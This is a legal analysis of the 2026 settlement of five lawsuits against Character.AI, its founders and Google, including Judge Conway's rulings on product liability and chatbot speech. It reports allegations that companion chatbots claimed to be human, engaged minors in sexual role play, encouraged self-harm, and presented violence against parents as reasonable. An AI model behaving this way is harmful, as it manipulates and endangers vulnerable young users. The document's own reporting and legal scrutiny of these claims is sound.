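# What the January 2026 Character.AI settlement means for chatbot product liability

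## The lawsuits and how they were settled

The Character.AI settlement ended one of the first groups of American lawsuits in which families blamed a chatbot company for harm to their children, including two deaths by suicide. In January 2026 four defendants agreed to it in outline: Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had rehired both men and licensed the company's technology. The families had sued mainly under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Judges and legislatures developed that law for things like cars, drugs and power tools. The settlement left open how far it applies to a program that writes conversation, because the parties settled before any judge or jury decided whether the companies were liable.

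### The app and the company

Character.AI offered companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character in continuing conversation. Users exchanged messages with "Characters". The company supplied some, including fictional people, celebrities and interviewers, and users could make others by typing in a name, a description and a definition. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway described the app using facts from the plaintiff's complaint, as judges must at that early stage. According to the complaint, a custom Character depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data, and less on what the user had typed. The design imitated an app for messaging other people. An ellipsis appeared while a Character was "typing", replies contained stammers and fillers such as "Uhm", and many Characters said they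 were real people when users asked.

The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month. Until August 2024, it was rated suitable for children twelve and over. By November 2024, users had downloaded it more than ten million times.

The families also sued Google. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports their lawyers' argument that Google bore responsibility because the founders of Character Technologies had developed the underlying technology while working there. Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a large language model (a system trained on huge quantities of text to generate text) for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. *Google-Tied AI Startup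 Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that investors valued the start-up at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Google began supplying it with computing power two months later. In August 2024, a $2.7 billion deal gave Google a licence to the company's model and brought the founders and several colleagues back onto Google's staff.

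### The five suits

Megan Garcia, of Orlando, filed the first suit on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide on 28 February that year. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case page by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two organisations that represented her, calls her case the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

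According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and within a couple of months could not stop. He talked mostly with Characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media. Garcia alleged that the company had no adequate response in place when her son began to write about harming himself, and that he was exchanging messages with a Character shortly before he died.

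Two Texas families sued that December. The family of a 17-year-old boy alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself and had presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which had also represented Garcia, brought all of them. The Seattle firm sues technology companies on behalf of families. Every suit originally named the same five defendants: Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia later dropped Alphabet from hers.

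The table draws on Moen's docket summary in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) and the Social Media Victims Law Center's announcement of the September suits (2025). The second Colorado case number comes from Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Everything in the table's last column is an allegation.

| Suit | Federal court | Filed | Plaintiffs | What they alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
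| *Garcia*, 6:24-cv-01903 | Middle District of Florida | 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia and Sewell Setzer Jr., for the estate of Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices |
| *A.F.* and *A.R.*, 2:24-cv-01014 | Eastern District of Texas | 9 December 2024 | Two parents, for their children | Strict liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices; sexual abuse by chatbots and encouragement of self-harm and violence |
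| *Montoya*, 1:25-cv-02907 | District of Colorado | 15 September 2025 | Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, parents of Juliana Peralta, 13 | A defective and manipulative design that contributed to their daughter's death |
| *E.S.*, 1:25-cv-02906 | District of Colorado | 15 September 2025 | E.S. and K.S., for their daughter T.S., 13 | Obscene conversations that left the girl isolated and confused |
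| *P.J.* | Northern District of New York | 15 September 2025 | P.J., for her daughter "Nina", 15 | Sexual role play and emotional manipulation; a fraudulent age rating in Google's app store |

Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell, but her parents sued almost a year after Garcia did. They alleged that she had told chatbots on the app several times that she meant to end her life, and that the company didn't intervene or direct her to help. In December 2024, Nina's mother read about Sewell's death and blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and survived. T.S. needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents vetted every app she asked for and blocked internet access with Family Link, Google's parental-control service, but in August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI. Gold reported for CNN that two of the September complaints also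 criticized Family Link, alleging that it had led parents to think the app was safe.

Those last allegations widened the case against Google. Earlier plaintiffs had argued that Google was liable for its part in creating the chatbot. The September plaintiffs also complained about services Google ran under its own name.

### The legal claims

Garcia's suit best shows how the families tried to apply product liability law to a chatbot. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) contained eleven counts. Four were ordinary product claims, which alleged defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

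Under **strict liability**, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Garcia would not have needed to prove what anyone at Character Technologies knew or intended to win her design claim. Applying strict liability to AI is contentious. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who objects that courts cannot know enough to weigh all its consequences. He thinks it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see in any single case.

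**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies knew, or should have known, that the app would harm a significant number of children, and that a reasonable company would have built a safer one. She also alleged that the company had deliberately sought out young users and therefore owed a heightened duty of care. She added a count of negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a protective statute can itself establish carelessness, based on statutes against the sexual solicitation of minors.

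A **design defect** is a danger built into every unit of a product by the way it was designed. A plaintiff commonly proves one by pointing to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, and Garcia's complaint has a list of them:

- limiting the app to adults, or using the subscription fee as a barrier to children;
- parental controls, and privacy settings that protect young users by default;
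- clear warnings in the app and an easy way to report harmful exchanges;
- removing the features that made the chatbots seem human.

She argued that such changes would have cost the company little or nothing. Age checks and reporting tools can be added without changing the chatbot itself, but the last change went further because the company was selling the Characters' human manner. Garcia's lawyers treated that manner as a hazard in itself. They cited the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to credit a conversational program with human understanding, and argued that children were especially prone to it.

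**Failure to warn** is liability for not telling users about a risk the maker knew or should have known about. Garcia claimed that the company had advertised the app as suitable for children even though it knew of the dangers, and that she would have kept her son off it if she had been told of them. She argued that a warning was feasible because the app's age rating was raised in July or August 2024, months after his death.

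In her remaining counts, Garcia sued for wrongful death, the loss of her son's companionship and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also sought to recover the benefit the company had drawn from Sewell's subscription and personal data. Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, she challenged, among other things, Characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. To pre-empt that defence, her lawyers pleaded that Character.AI produced its content itself.

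Causation, which all the death and injury claims required, would have been the hard part to prove at trial. Garcia relied on the timing of her son's decline, his therapist's view that some form of addiction was causing it, and the record of his conversations. A jury would have had to decide whether that was enough, given that the therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, but no jury heard the evidence. The defendants' main arguments were that the First Amendment barred all the claims and that the app was not a product. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

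By the end of 2025 the suits were at very different stages. Judge Conway had allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. In Texas the parties had spent months disputing whether one child's claims belonged in private arbitration. Mealey's (2025) reported that October, in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit*, that an arbitrator had found they did not and a magistrate judge had then let them resume in court. The Colorado and New York cases were less than four months old.

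### From notice to dismissal

The first sign of a settlement came on 6 January 2026, when the parties in a Texas case asked the court to pause it. They told the judge they had reached an agreement that would probably resolve similar cases as well, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

The Florida parties filed their notice the next day, reporting a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", as quoted in Dawn. A settlement in principle is an agreement on the main terms that the parties still have to write up and sign. Judge Conway immediately dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause. In the CNN report *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy counted four other cases that the defendants had settled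 in New York, Colorado and Texas. These and Garcia's are the five cases in the table.

On 13 January the Social Media Victims Law Center confirmed that the deal covered every suit it had brought for families against Character.AI. The firm's joint statement with the company, which Legal Newsline printed, described a "comprehensive settlement in principle of all claims" by families over alleged injuries to minors. A settlement binds only those who join it, so a state enforcing its own laws, or a family that had not signed, could still sue.

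The rest of the settlement process took nine months. Much of the press treated the matter as finished in January, but *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) still referred in mid-February to settlements that "may soon arrive". The 90 days in Judge Conway's first order ran out on 7 April, but the parties did not file their final papers until October, so they evidently had longer.

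Part of the delay came from the need for court approval. The five suits concerned six children, two of whom had died. Children cannot bind themselves to a settlement, and a court usually checks that the terms are fair to the child before they take effect. Settlements for a dead person's estate often need approval too.

Moen reconstructs the final steps from the dockets. In July 2026 a California probate court approved what the New York plaintiff's later notice called a "global settlement" between the same defendants and "numerous claimants". A court-appointed referee approved each individual settlement on 11 October. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the next day. On 15 October Garcia filed her notice of dismissal, stating that all the required court approvals had been obtained. The Texas case ended on 21 October, on a joint motion. Both dismissals were with prejudice, so the plaintiffs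 cannot bring the same claims again.

Moen's summary, on the website of the app maker veisund, is this report's only source for the July approval and the October dates. It quotes the filings directly, and one independent report fits it well. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that at the end of July the parties in Colorado told their judges they had signed settlement agreements and were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement". That would be expected if a court had approved the overall deal and the individual approvals were still to come.

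Moen counts four family suits as dismissed with prejudice in October, one fewer than the five from January. By elimination, the fifth is one of the two in Colorado, where the parties had already signed, so a late filing is more likely than a collapsed deal. It is also unclear whether "numerous claimants" means only the families in the five suits or includes others who made claims against the company but never went to court.

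### What is public and what is not

The public filings confirm the settlement, identify the parties to the lawsuits, and show that the claims are over. They contain no admission of liability, as Nolan noted when the first notices appeared. Settlements usually don't, so the omission is little evidence of how strong the claims were. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more.

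The settlement terms are not on the docket, and neither the amount the families received nor each defendant's share of it is public. The split matters because Google could easily have paid any plausible sum, while Character Technologies was months from bankruptcy. If Google paid most of it, the settlement would be better evidence of the exposure of large companies that license and fund chatbot makers than of the exposure of the makers themselves. Google did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

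It is also unknown whether the defendants accepted any obligations about their future conduct. Besides money, Garcia had asked for a court order requiring filters on harmful content, warnings to children and parents, limits on the use of minors' data in training, and "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data. The agreement could include any or none of these. The joint statement of 13 January does not resolve the question. It praises the safety steps that Character.AI had already taken and promises to press other companies to adopt similar standards. The largest of those steps, an end to open-ended chat for users under 18, dates from the autumn of 2025, before the parties announced any deal. The statement does indicate that the families kept some freedom to speak, since it says they will continue their "education and advocacy efforts" on the safety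 of AI design.

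## What the Florida court ruled before the settlement

In an order signed on 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the rest proceed against Character Technologies and Google. She put off deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders. Alphabet left the case because Garcia's lawyers said at the 28 April hearing that they no longer wished to sue it. The parties announced their settlement less than eight months after the order.

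### What a motion to dismiss tests

The defendants had filed motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a suit early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not make the defendant liable. Judge Conway therefore had to accept Garcia's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in her favour. She did not have to accept legal conclusions presented as facts, and the allegations had to make liability plausible. When she wrote that Google might have known the app was defective, for instance, she meant that a jury could infer it if Garcia proved her allegations, which Google could not yet answer with its own evidence.

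Google and the founders also argued that Garcia had lumped the defendants together, so that none of them could tell what they were accused of. Judge Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought it gave them fair notice.

### The app as a product

Strict liability in Florida applies only to products, and the defendants said Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts follow a section of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. That section does not define "product", but its examples are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The next edition of the *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes things like electricity when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods.

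Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Judge Conway cited a case in which a mother blamed a video game for the stabbing of her son, and another about *Dungeons & Dragons* literature. The plaintiffs lost both product claims because the alleged harm came from what the works expressed. Some judges have treated software as a product when the alleged harm came from something else. In 2022 a Florida trial judge did so with the ride-hailing app Lyft, in a suit by a person hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. A federal magistrate judge later recommended the same treatment for the dating app Grindr, which allegedly had no tools to detect users' ages. Neither decision carries much weight as authority, because the Lyft ruling came from a trial court and the Grindr parties ended their case before the district judge acted on the recommendation.

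Garcia's complaint objected both to what the Characters had said about sex and suicide and to design choices such as the missing age checks and reporting tools, the Characters' human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. Judge Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that Sewell may have been harmed through conversations, but that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

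Judge Conway's ruling was narrower than Garcia's side made it sound. It was about the app, covered only some of the allegations against it, and included no finding that the app was defective. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by contrast, presents the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product.

### Applying the line between design and expression

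The missing age check is easy to classify as a matter of product design. Garcia alleged that the app let in a 14-year-old without confirming his age. A jury could judge that choice without reading any messages, and the company could have fixed it without changing any Character's dialogue. But a missing age check only hurts a child if the app then exposes him to something harmful, so the jury would still have had to read the messages to decide what the omission had caused.

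A Character's romantic words are harder to classify as expression or design. The one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen asked Sewell to stay faithful to her and to ignore other women's romantic interest. A claim that those words harmed him would be about expression, much like the failed claim over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a lawyer could present the same exchange as evidence of a design defect, arguing that the company built a model that plays a possessive lover, offered it to minors and gave them no way to turn the romance off.

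Redescribing words as design would be a trick in the case of a novel, because designing the book and choosing its words are the same act. It has more substance for a chatbot, because nobody at Character Technologies wrote the line about other women. Its engineers made choices about training and settings that made such replies likely. But users experience those choices only as words, and the company could not have made the Character less possessive without changing what it said.

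Judge Conway did not work through this difficulty. She listed human mannerisms among the design choices, but these include both the "typing" ellipsis, which is part of the interface, and "Uhm", which is text from the model. An option to exclude indecent content has the same problem, because someone has to decide which content is indecent.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is part of the developer's expression. He adds that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so lacking them cannot make an app defective. That last argument was too broad. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v.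 Paxton*. His main objection seems right about mannerisms and romance, where the alleged defect is how the model talks, but it is less convincing about a reporting button, which a company can add whatever its chatbots say.

### Whether the output is speech

The defendants argued that a Character's messages are speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive. Judge Conway first considered whether a company could rely on its users' rights. Litigants can normally assert only their own rights, but courts are lenient with sellers whose customers would lose access to something. The Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who had to wait three years longer than women to buy weak beer. Judge Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position and allowed it to assert its users' rights.

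The company then had to show that the messages were speech. Its lawyers compared Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, since courts have protected both kinds of interaction. Judge Conway replied that the answer depended on how a chatbot resembles a protected medium. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. She wrote that the defendants had not shown how this reasoning applied to a language model and had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

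Judge Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's non-binding concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett wrote that when an algorithm carries out its owner's decision to exclude a particular message, a person has made an expressive choice. She asked, without deciding, whether anyone has made such a choice when the owner tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves it to work out what that means. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of the AI tool, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

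The ruling left the defendants free to argue again, once there was evidence, that the Constitution protects chatbot output. The court did not rule that such output is unprotected, although NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, described the ruling that way when it called for an appeal.

Critics found the doubt strange. Goldman argued that stringing words together is speech, and that the open question is who is speaking. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) answered that developers express themselves in how they train and tune a model, and users do so in what they type. It also objected to a footnote in which Judge Conway observed that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights, although nobody had said it did. FIRE's account supplies much of the explanation that she found missing, but the group wrote it a month after the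 order.

Whether the Characters' replies are speech also affects the product ruling, because Judge Conway had excluded "ideas or expressions" from product liability. That exclusion covers little if the replies express nothing. If a later court had found that they express ideas, more of Garcia's case would have fallen under the exclusion, and the defendants would have gained a constitutional defence.

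### Google's part

Garcia made two arguments for holding Google liable despite its defence that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and Judge Conway provisionally accepted both.

One theory against Google was that it had supplied a component. The maker of a part is liable if the part is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and that integration creates the defect. Judge Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology like LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without processors supplied through Google's cloud service. The defect she identified was the model's humanlike manner, so the component claim rested on the kind of allegation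 that is hardest to separate from expression.

Shazeer later disputed these facts under oath. His August 2025 declaration is among the court filings that Garcia gave a Senate subcommittee with *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025). He stated that the model built on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, proprietary code or data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the start-up's computing power until March 2023. Shazeer had an obvious interest in the outcome, but evidence like this could have badly weakened the component claim at a later stage. Judge Conway had none of it when she ruled in May.

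Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires substantial help with someone else's wrongdoing and actual knowledge of it, not just carelessness about warning signs. For knowledge, Judge Conway relied on allegations that Google's own staff had studied and reported on the dangers of LaMDA. For substantial help, she pointed to Google's cloud services. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding terrorists who used the same service as everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google, by contrast, had tailored its services to one customer's needs.

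The inference about knowledge is the weaker of the two because, as Goldman points out, Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the concerns about LaMDA before Sewell used the app. He also worries that the component theory would make any supplier of a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. Judge Conway's treatment of published technology only partly addresses this concern, since a supplier that licenses a defective model for use in someone else's app could still be liable for the model itself.

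### Negligence and the remaining claims

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. In Florida, a duty to prevent someone's suicide usually comes from custody, such as a hospital's custody of a confined patient, and Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son. Judge Conway found a duty under the more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks and released the app anyway. The rule could cover many other chatbots, because almost any popular one poses a foreseeable risk to someone.

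Most of the other claims survived on thinner reasoning:

- **Failure to warn.** The defendants said Garcia should have shown that she normally monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring that. It was enough to allege that Garcia would have acted on a warning.
- **Negligence per se.** The statute forbids simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether written role play qualifies, so the claim stayed in.
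- **Deceptive trade practices.** Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the Characters were real. She had not specifically alleged that he believed the "therapist" Characters held licences.
- **Unjust enrichment.** Judge Conway would not yet say whether access to the app was a fair return for Sewell's personal data. Google could be liable only if it had received his data directly, and not merely because it had access to models trained on users' data.

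The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not allow Garcia to amend it. Florida courts reserve that claim for outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and all of the conduct here took place online. Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was aimed at Sewell, and Garcia, his mother, was not present.

### The refused appeal

Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that Google strongly disagreed with the decision and that Character.AI would keep fighting the case. Both companies then tried to appeal the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The trial judge can permit an appeal if the ruling depends on a controlling and debatable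 question of law and an early answer might significantly shorten the case.

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the speech question immediately and for the case to be paused in the meantime. Google filed its own motion on aiding and abetting, with support from the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also backed an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). FIRE stressed how long an early ruling on a new technology can last, citing *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 decision whose broad reading of Section 230 hundreds of courts later adopted.

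Judge Conway turned down four requests to file outside briefs because she considered the briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). The family's lawyers conceded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but said that answering them would do little to advance the case (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025).

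On 15 July, the judge refused to let either company appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) summarises two reasons. The case would continue even if the appeal court reversed her, and that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, so the question was not one of law alone. FIRE had argued the opposite on both points. Her first reason fits the way she had divided the product claims, because a ruling that the Characters' messages were speech would not obviously end a complaint about missing age checks. Because she refused, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, never reviewed her earlier order before the parties settled.

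### The founders and the last months of the case

Shazeer and De Freitas argued separately that the Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded in the spring of 2025 that neither had personal dealings with Florida that would let a court there hear claims against him. She relied instead on an exception for a shareholder who is a company's "alter ego". She had to show that the founders dominated Character Technologies so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

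Judge Conway thought some of the complaint's allegations "conceivably could support" the theory, such as the claim that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. The founders had not addressed the theory in their sworn statements because they had not noticed it in the complaint, which never named it. Conway postponed the question, denying their motions but letting them try again after 90 days, during which Garcia could collect evidence. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised Garcia's lawyers, overstates the ruling in its *Litigation Case Study* when it says Conway "pierced the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible for their company's acts.

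Garcia filed a revised complaint on 1 July that added Sewell's father as a plaintiff and dropped the failed claim. Shazeer renewed his motion on 19 August, after handing over about 430 documents. In the filings that Garcia gave the Senate, Shazeer's lawyers argued that the exception covers only companies resident in Florida, and that Character Technologies was a Delaware corporation based in California. They also described it as an ordinary company with a board, outside accountants and investors who had provided nearly all its money. Shazeer had been a minority shareholder since March 2023.

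Garcia's lawyers answered in September that Shazeer had controlled the company in practice. They quoted his remark that the founders had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". They also argued for the first time that a court can hear claims against an officer who personally takes part in the wrongdoing. This theory fits Shazeer's role better than the claim that a company with 150 employees had no existence apart from him. But it is hard to reconcile with Garcia's earlier concession that only the alter-ego exception could bring the founders before a Florida court.

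Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had reviewed further messages from the minutes before her son's death, but that she could not read them herself because Character Technologies had claimed they were trade secrets.

In early December 2025, a month before the settlement notices, the two sides were still arguing over whether a founder belonged in the case. Law360's dated list of its coverage, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, includes neither a ruling on his motion nor a trial date.

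## How lawyers and commentators read the settlement

The companies and the families said almost nothing publicly about why they settled, so lawyers, campaigners and reporters offered explanations, most of them in January 2026 and without knowing the terms. Some saw the settlement as a sign that families can hold chatbot companies accountable for foreseeable harm to children. Others regretted that the leading case ended before a court could decide whether the law makes companies liable for such harm. A more modest reading is that the companies paid to remove a risk, as defendants often do, and that the settlement doesn't show whether the families' claims had merit.

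### What the two sides said

Matthew Bergman, whose firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought all five suits, would not comment on the agreement to CNN, Duffy reported. Google, Character Technologies and the families' law firms also declined to comment to the Washington Post, Tiku reported in *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026).

Bergman's firm commented on 13 January, in a joint statement with Character.AI that credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. The families' side had been much less positive in October 2025, when the company announced the largest of those steps, its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Meetali Jain directs the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia alongside Bergman's firm. In *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* (2025), she called the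 ban "a classic move in the tech industry's playbook", in which a company makes minimal changes after it has already harmed people. She conceded that it was a "good first step", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Garcia told the same outlet that the company's plan for checking ages was "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work.

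Jain's organisation did not join the January statement. The two sides probably agreed on the wording of the praise in it as part of the settlement, so it is poor evidence that the families' lawyers had changed their minds about the app.

### Accountability for foreseeable harm

The lawyer Ishita Sharma told the news site Decrypt that the settlement was a sign that AI companies may have to answer for foreseeable harm, particularly to minors. In the TechCrunch article *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases*, Loizos (2026) suggested that this might be the technology industry's first significant settlement over harm from AI, and that OpenAI and Meta must be "watching nervously" as they defended similar suits. The nervousness was her surmise, and she cited nobody at either company. JURIST, a legal news service, called the settlement a "landmark".

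The case for this view is that the defendants gave up the chance to win on their argument that the First Amendment barred every claim. A company confident of such a defence has good reason to keep litigating, because one win on appeal would help it in every later case, and Google could certainly have afforded to wait. But the defendants lost most of their motions in May 2025, failed to get an immediate appeal in July, and agreed within six months to settle with all the families. Lawyers for another chatbot company could reasonably conclude that a family with similar facts can get past the first stage, demand internal documents and obtain a payment. If so, the company has a reason to make its product safer for children even if no jury ever finds a chatbot maker liable.

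The other half of the argument is that the harm was foreseeable. After the Character.AI suits, no chatbot maker could plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger. In October 2025, JURIST reports, OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. That is 0.15 per cent, which fits OpenAI's description of such conversations, quoted by Calvert, as "extremely rare", but it is still a very large number of people for a company to know about. The lawsuits and the disclosure strengthen the case that harm is foreseeable, but the settlement adds little, because companies would have been on notice even if the Florida case had gone to trial.

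The same difficulty affects the claim that the settlement is a warning to founders. After the May 2025 order, the Tech Justice Law Project said that keeping Shazeer and De Freitas in the case had "implications for future cases" in which founders were instrumental to the harm. Both men then joined the settlement. Judge Conway had postponed deciding whether a Florida court could hear claims against them, and she never ruled on the question. Other founders now know that a family may sue them personally and that the suit may last more than a year, but not whether they would lose.

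Law firms that defend companies were already writing about Judge Conway's order in June 2025, seven months before the settlement. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* told clients to expect a "significant impact" on product liability law. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* described the issues as novel and promised further updates. A company that took their advice seriously would have felt exposed before anyone settled, so some of the pressure that commentators later attributed to the settlement probably came from the order.

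Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, responded on 7 January in its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026). Its policy counsel, Haley Hinkle, was pleased that the families would receive "some small measure of justice" but warned against seeing the settlement as the end of the matter. The New York Times also published part of her statement.

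Garcia had set a higher standard in her September 2025 Senate testimony, which Loizos quoted in January. She said the law should hold companies to account if they "knowingly design harmful AI technologies that kill kids". The settlement falls short of that standard if it is taken literally, since no court held anyone accountable and the defendants admitted nothing. It comes closer if accountability means that a company bears a cost for what its product allegedly did.

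### The ruling that never came

Eric Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor who had criticised Judge Conway's order, made the best-known version of this argument in Tiku's report for the Washington Post. In her paraphrase, he said the decision to settle "could prevent clear rulings" on whether AI companies are liable for what their models produce. She quoted him directly as saying that this legal question has "extraordinary implications for the potential future of generative AI", but he did not say the same of the settlement itself.

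Sharma told Decrypt that the settlement had left the standard for liability unclear and might lead other companies to settle out of public view. She rightly saw no conflict between this and her remark about accountability, since a company can pay for harm without anyone finding out what the law would have required of it. Goldman did not tell the Post that the deal would encourage quiet settlements.

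People can regret that the settlement left no ruling for opposite reasons. Goldman thought the line between an app's design and its expression was illusory, so a ruling he considered clear and correct might well have favoured the defendants. Someone who fears quiet settlements wants a court to examine the companies' conduct publicly, and probably expects the examination to reflect badly on them.

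The incentives on each side give good reason for the concern about quiet settlements. A chatbot maker that expects many lawsuits can protect itself in later cases by offering the most money where a damaging judgment looks most likely and letting weaker claims go to a decision. A family with only one case bears the whole risk of losing, and would have to relive a child's death in court to obtain a rule that mainly helped other people. Both sides may be acting sensibly, but over the years the published rulings will tend to come from cases that companies were content to fight.

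Garcia's case was well ahead of the Colorado and New York suits, so settling it probably meant losing an important chance for a ruling. The parties settled before Judge Conway could return to the questions she had put off, most importantly whether a Character's messages are speech.

The settlement was only partly "quiet." Its terms are confidential, but the complaint and the May 2025 order are public. Court filings revealed the deal, and the two sides issued a press statement about it nearly a week later. The legal question is still before the courts because, as Calvert pointed out in February, two suits against OpenAI also include strict product liability claims. A ruling in one of those cases would answer much of what Goldman wanted to know, unless OpenAI settles them first.

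Garcia's lawyers, like the defendants, passed up a chance for clarity when they opposed an immediate appeal on the speech question in 2025. Their position was reasonable because their duty was to one family. But an Eleventh Circuit decision would have come much closer than any jury verdict to the clear ruling that commentators wished for in January.

### Ordinary risk avoidance

The headline of Miller (2026), *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, sums up the most sceptical view. In this 9 January comment for MLex, a regulatory news service, Miller wrote that the two companies had "settled instead of fighting in court", in contrast to social media firms, which were weeks away from a trial over allegedly addictive design.

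Wilkins, a correspondent for the technology site Futurism, guessed in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children* that the companies had ample reason to make a generous offer because a trial might have exposed "their internal processes and communications" from when they were developing the chatbots. He cited no source for this motive and could not have known whether the offer was generous. But his guess is plausible, because Garcia's lawyers had already obtained hundreds of documents from Shazeer and could have read the worst of them to a jury.

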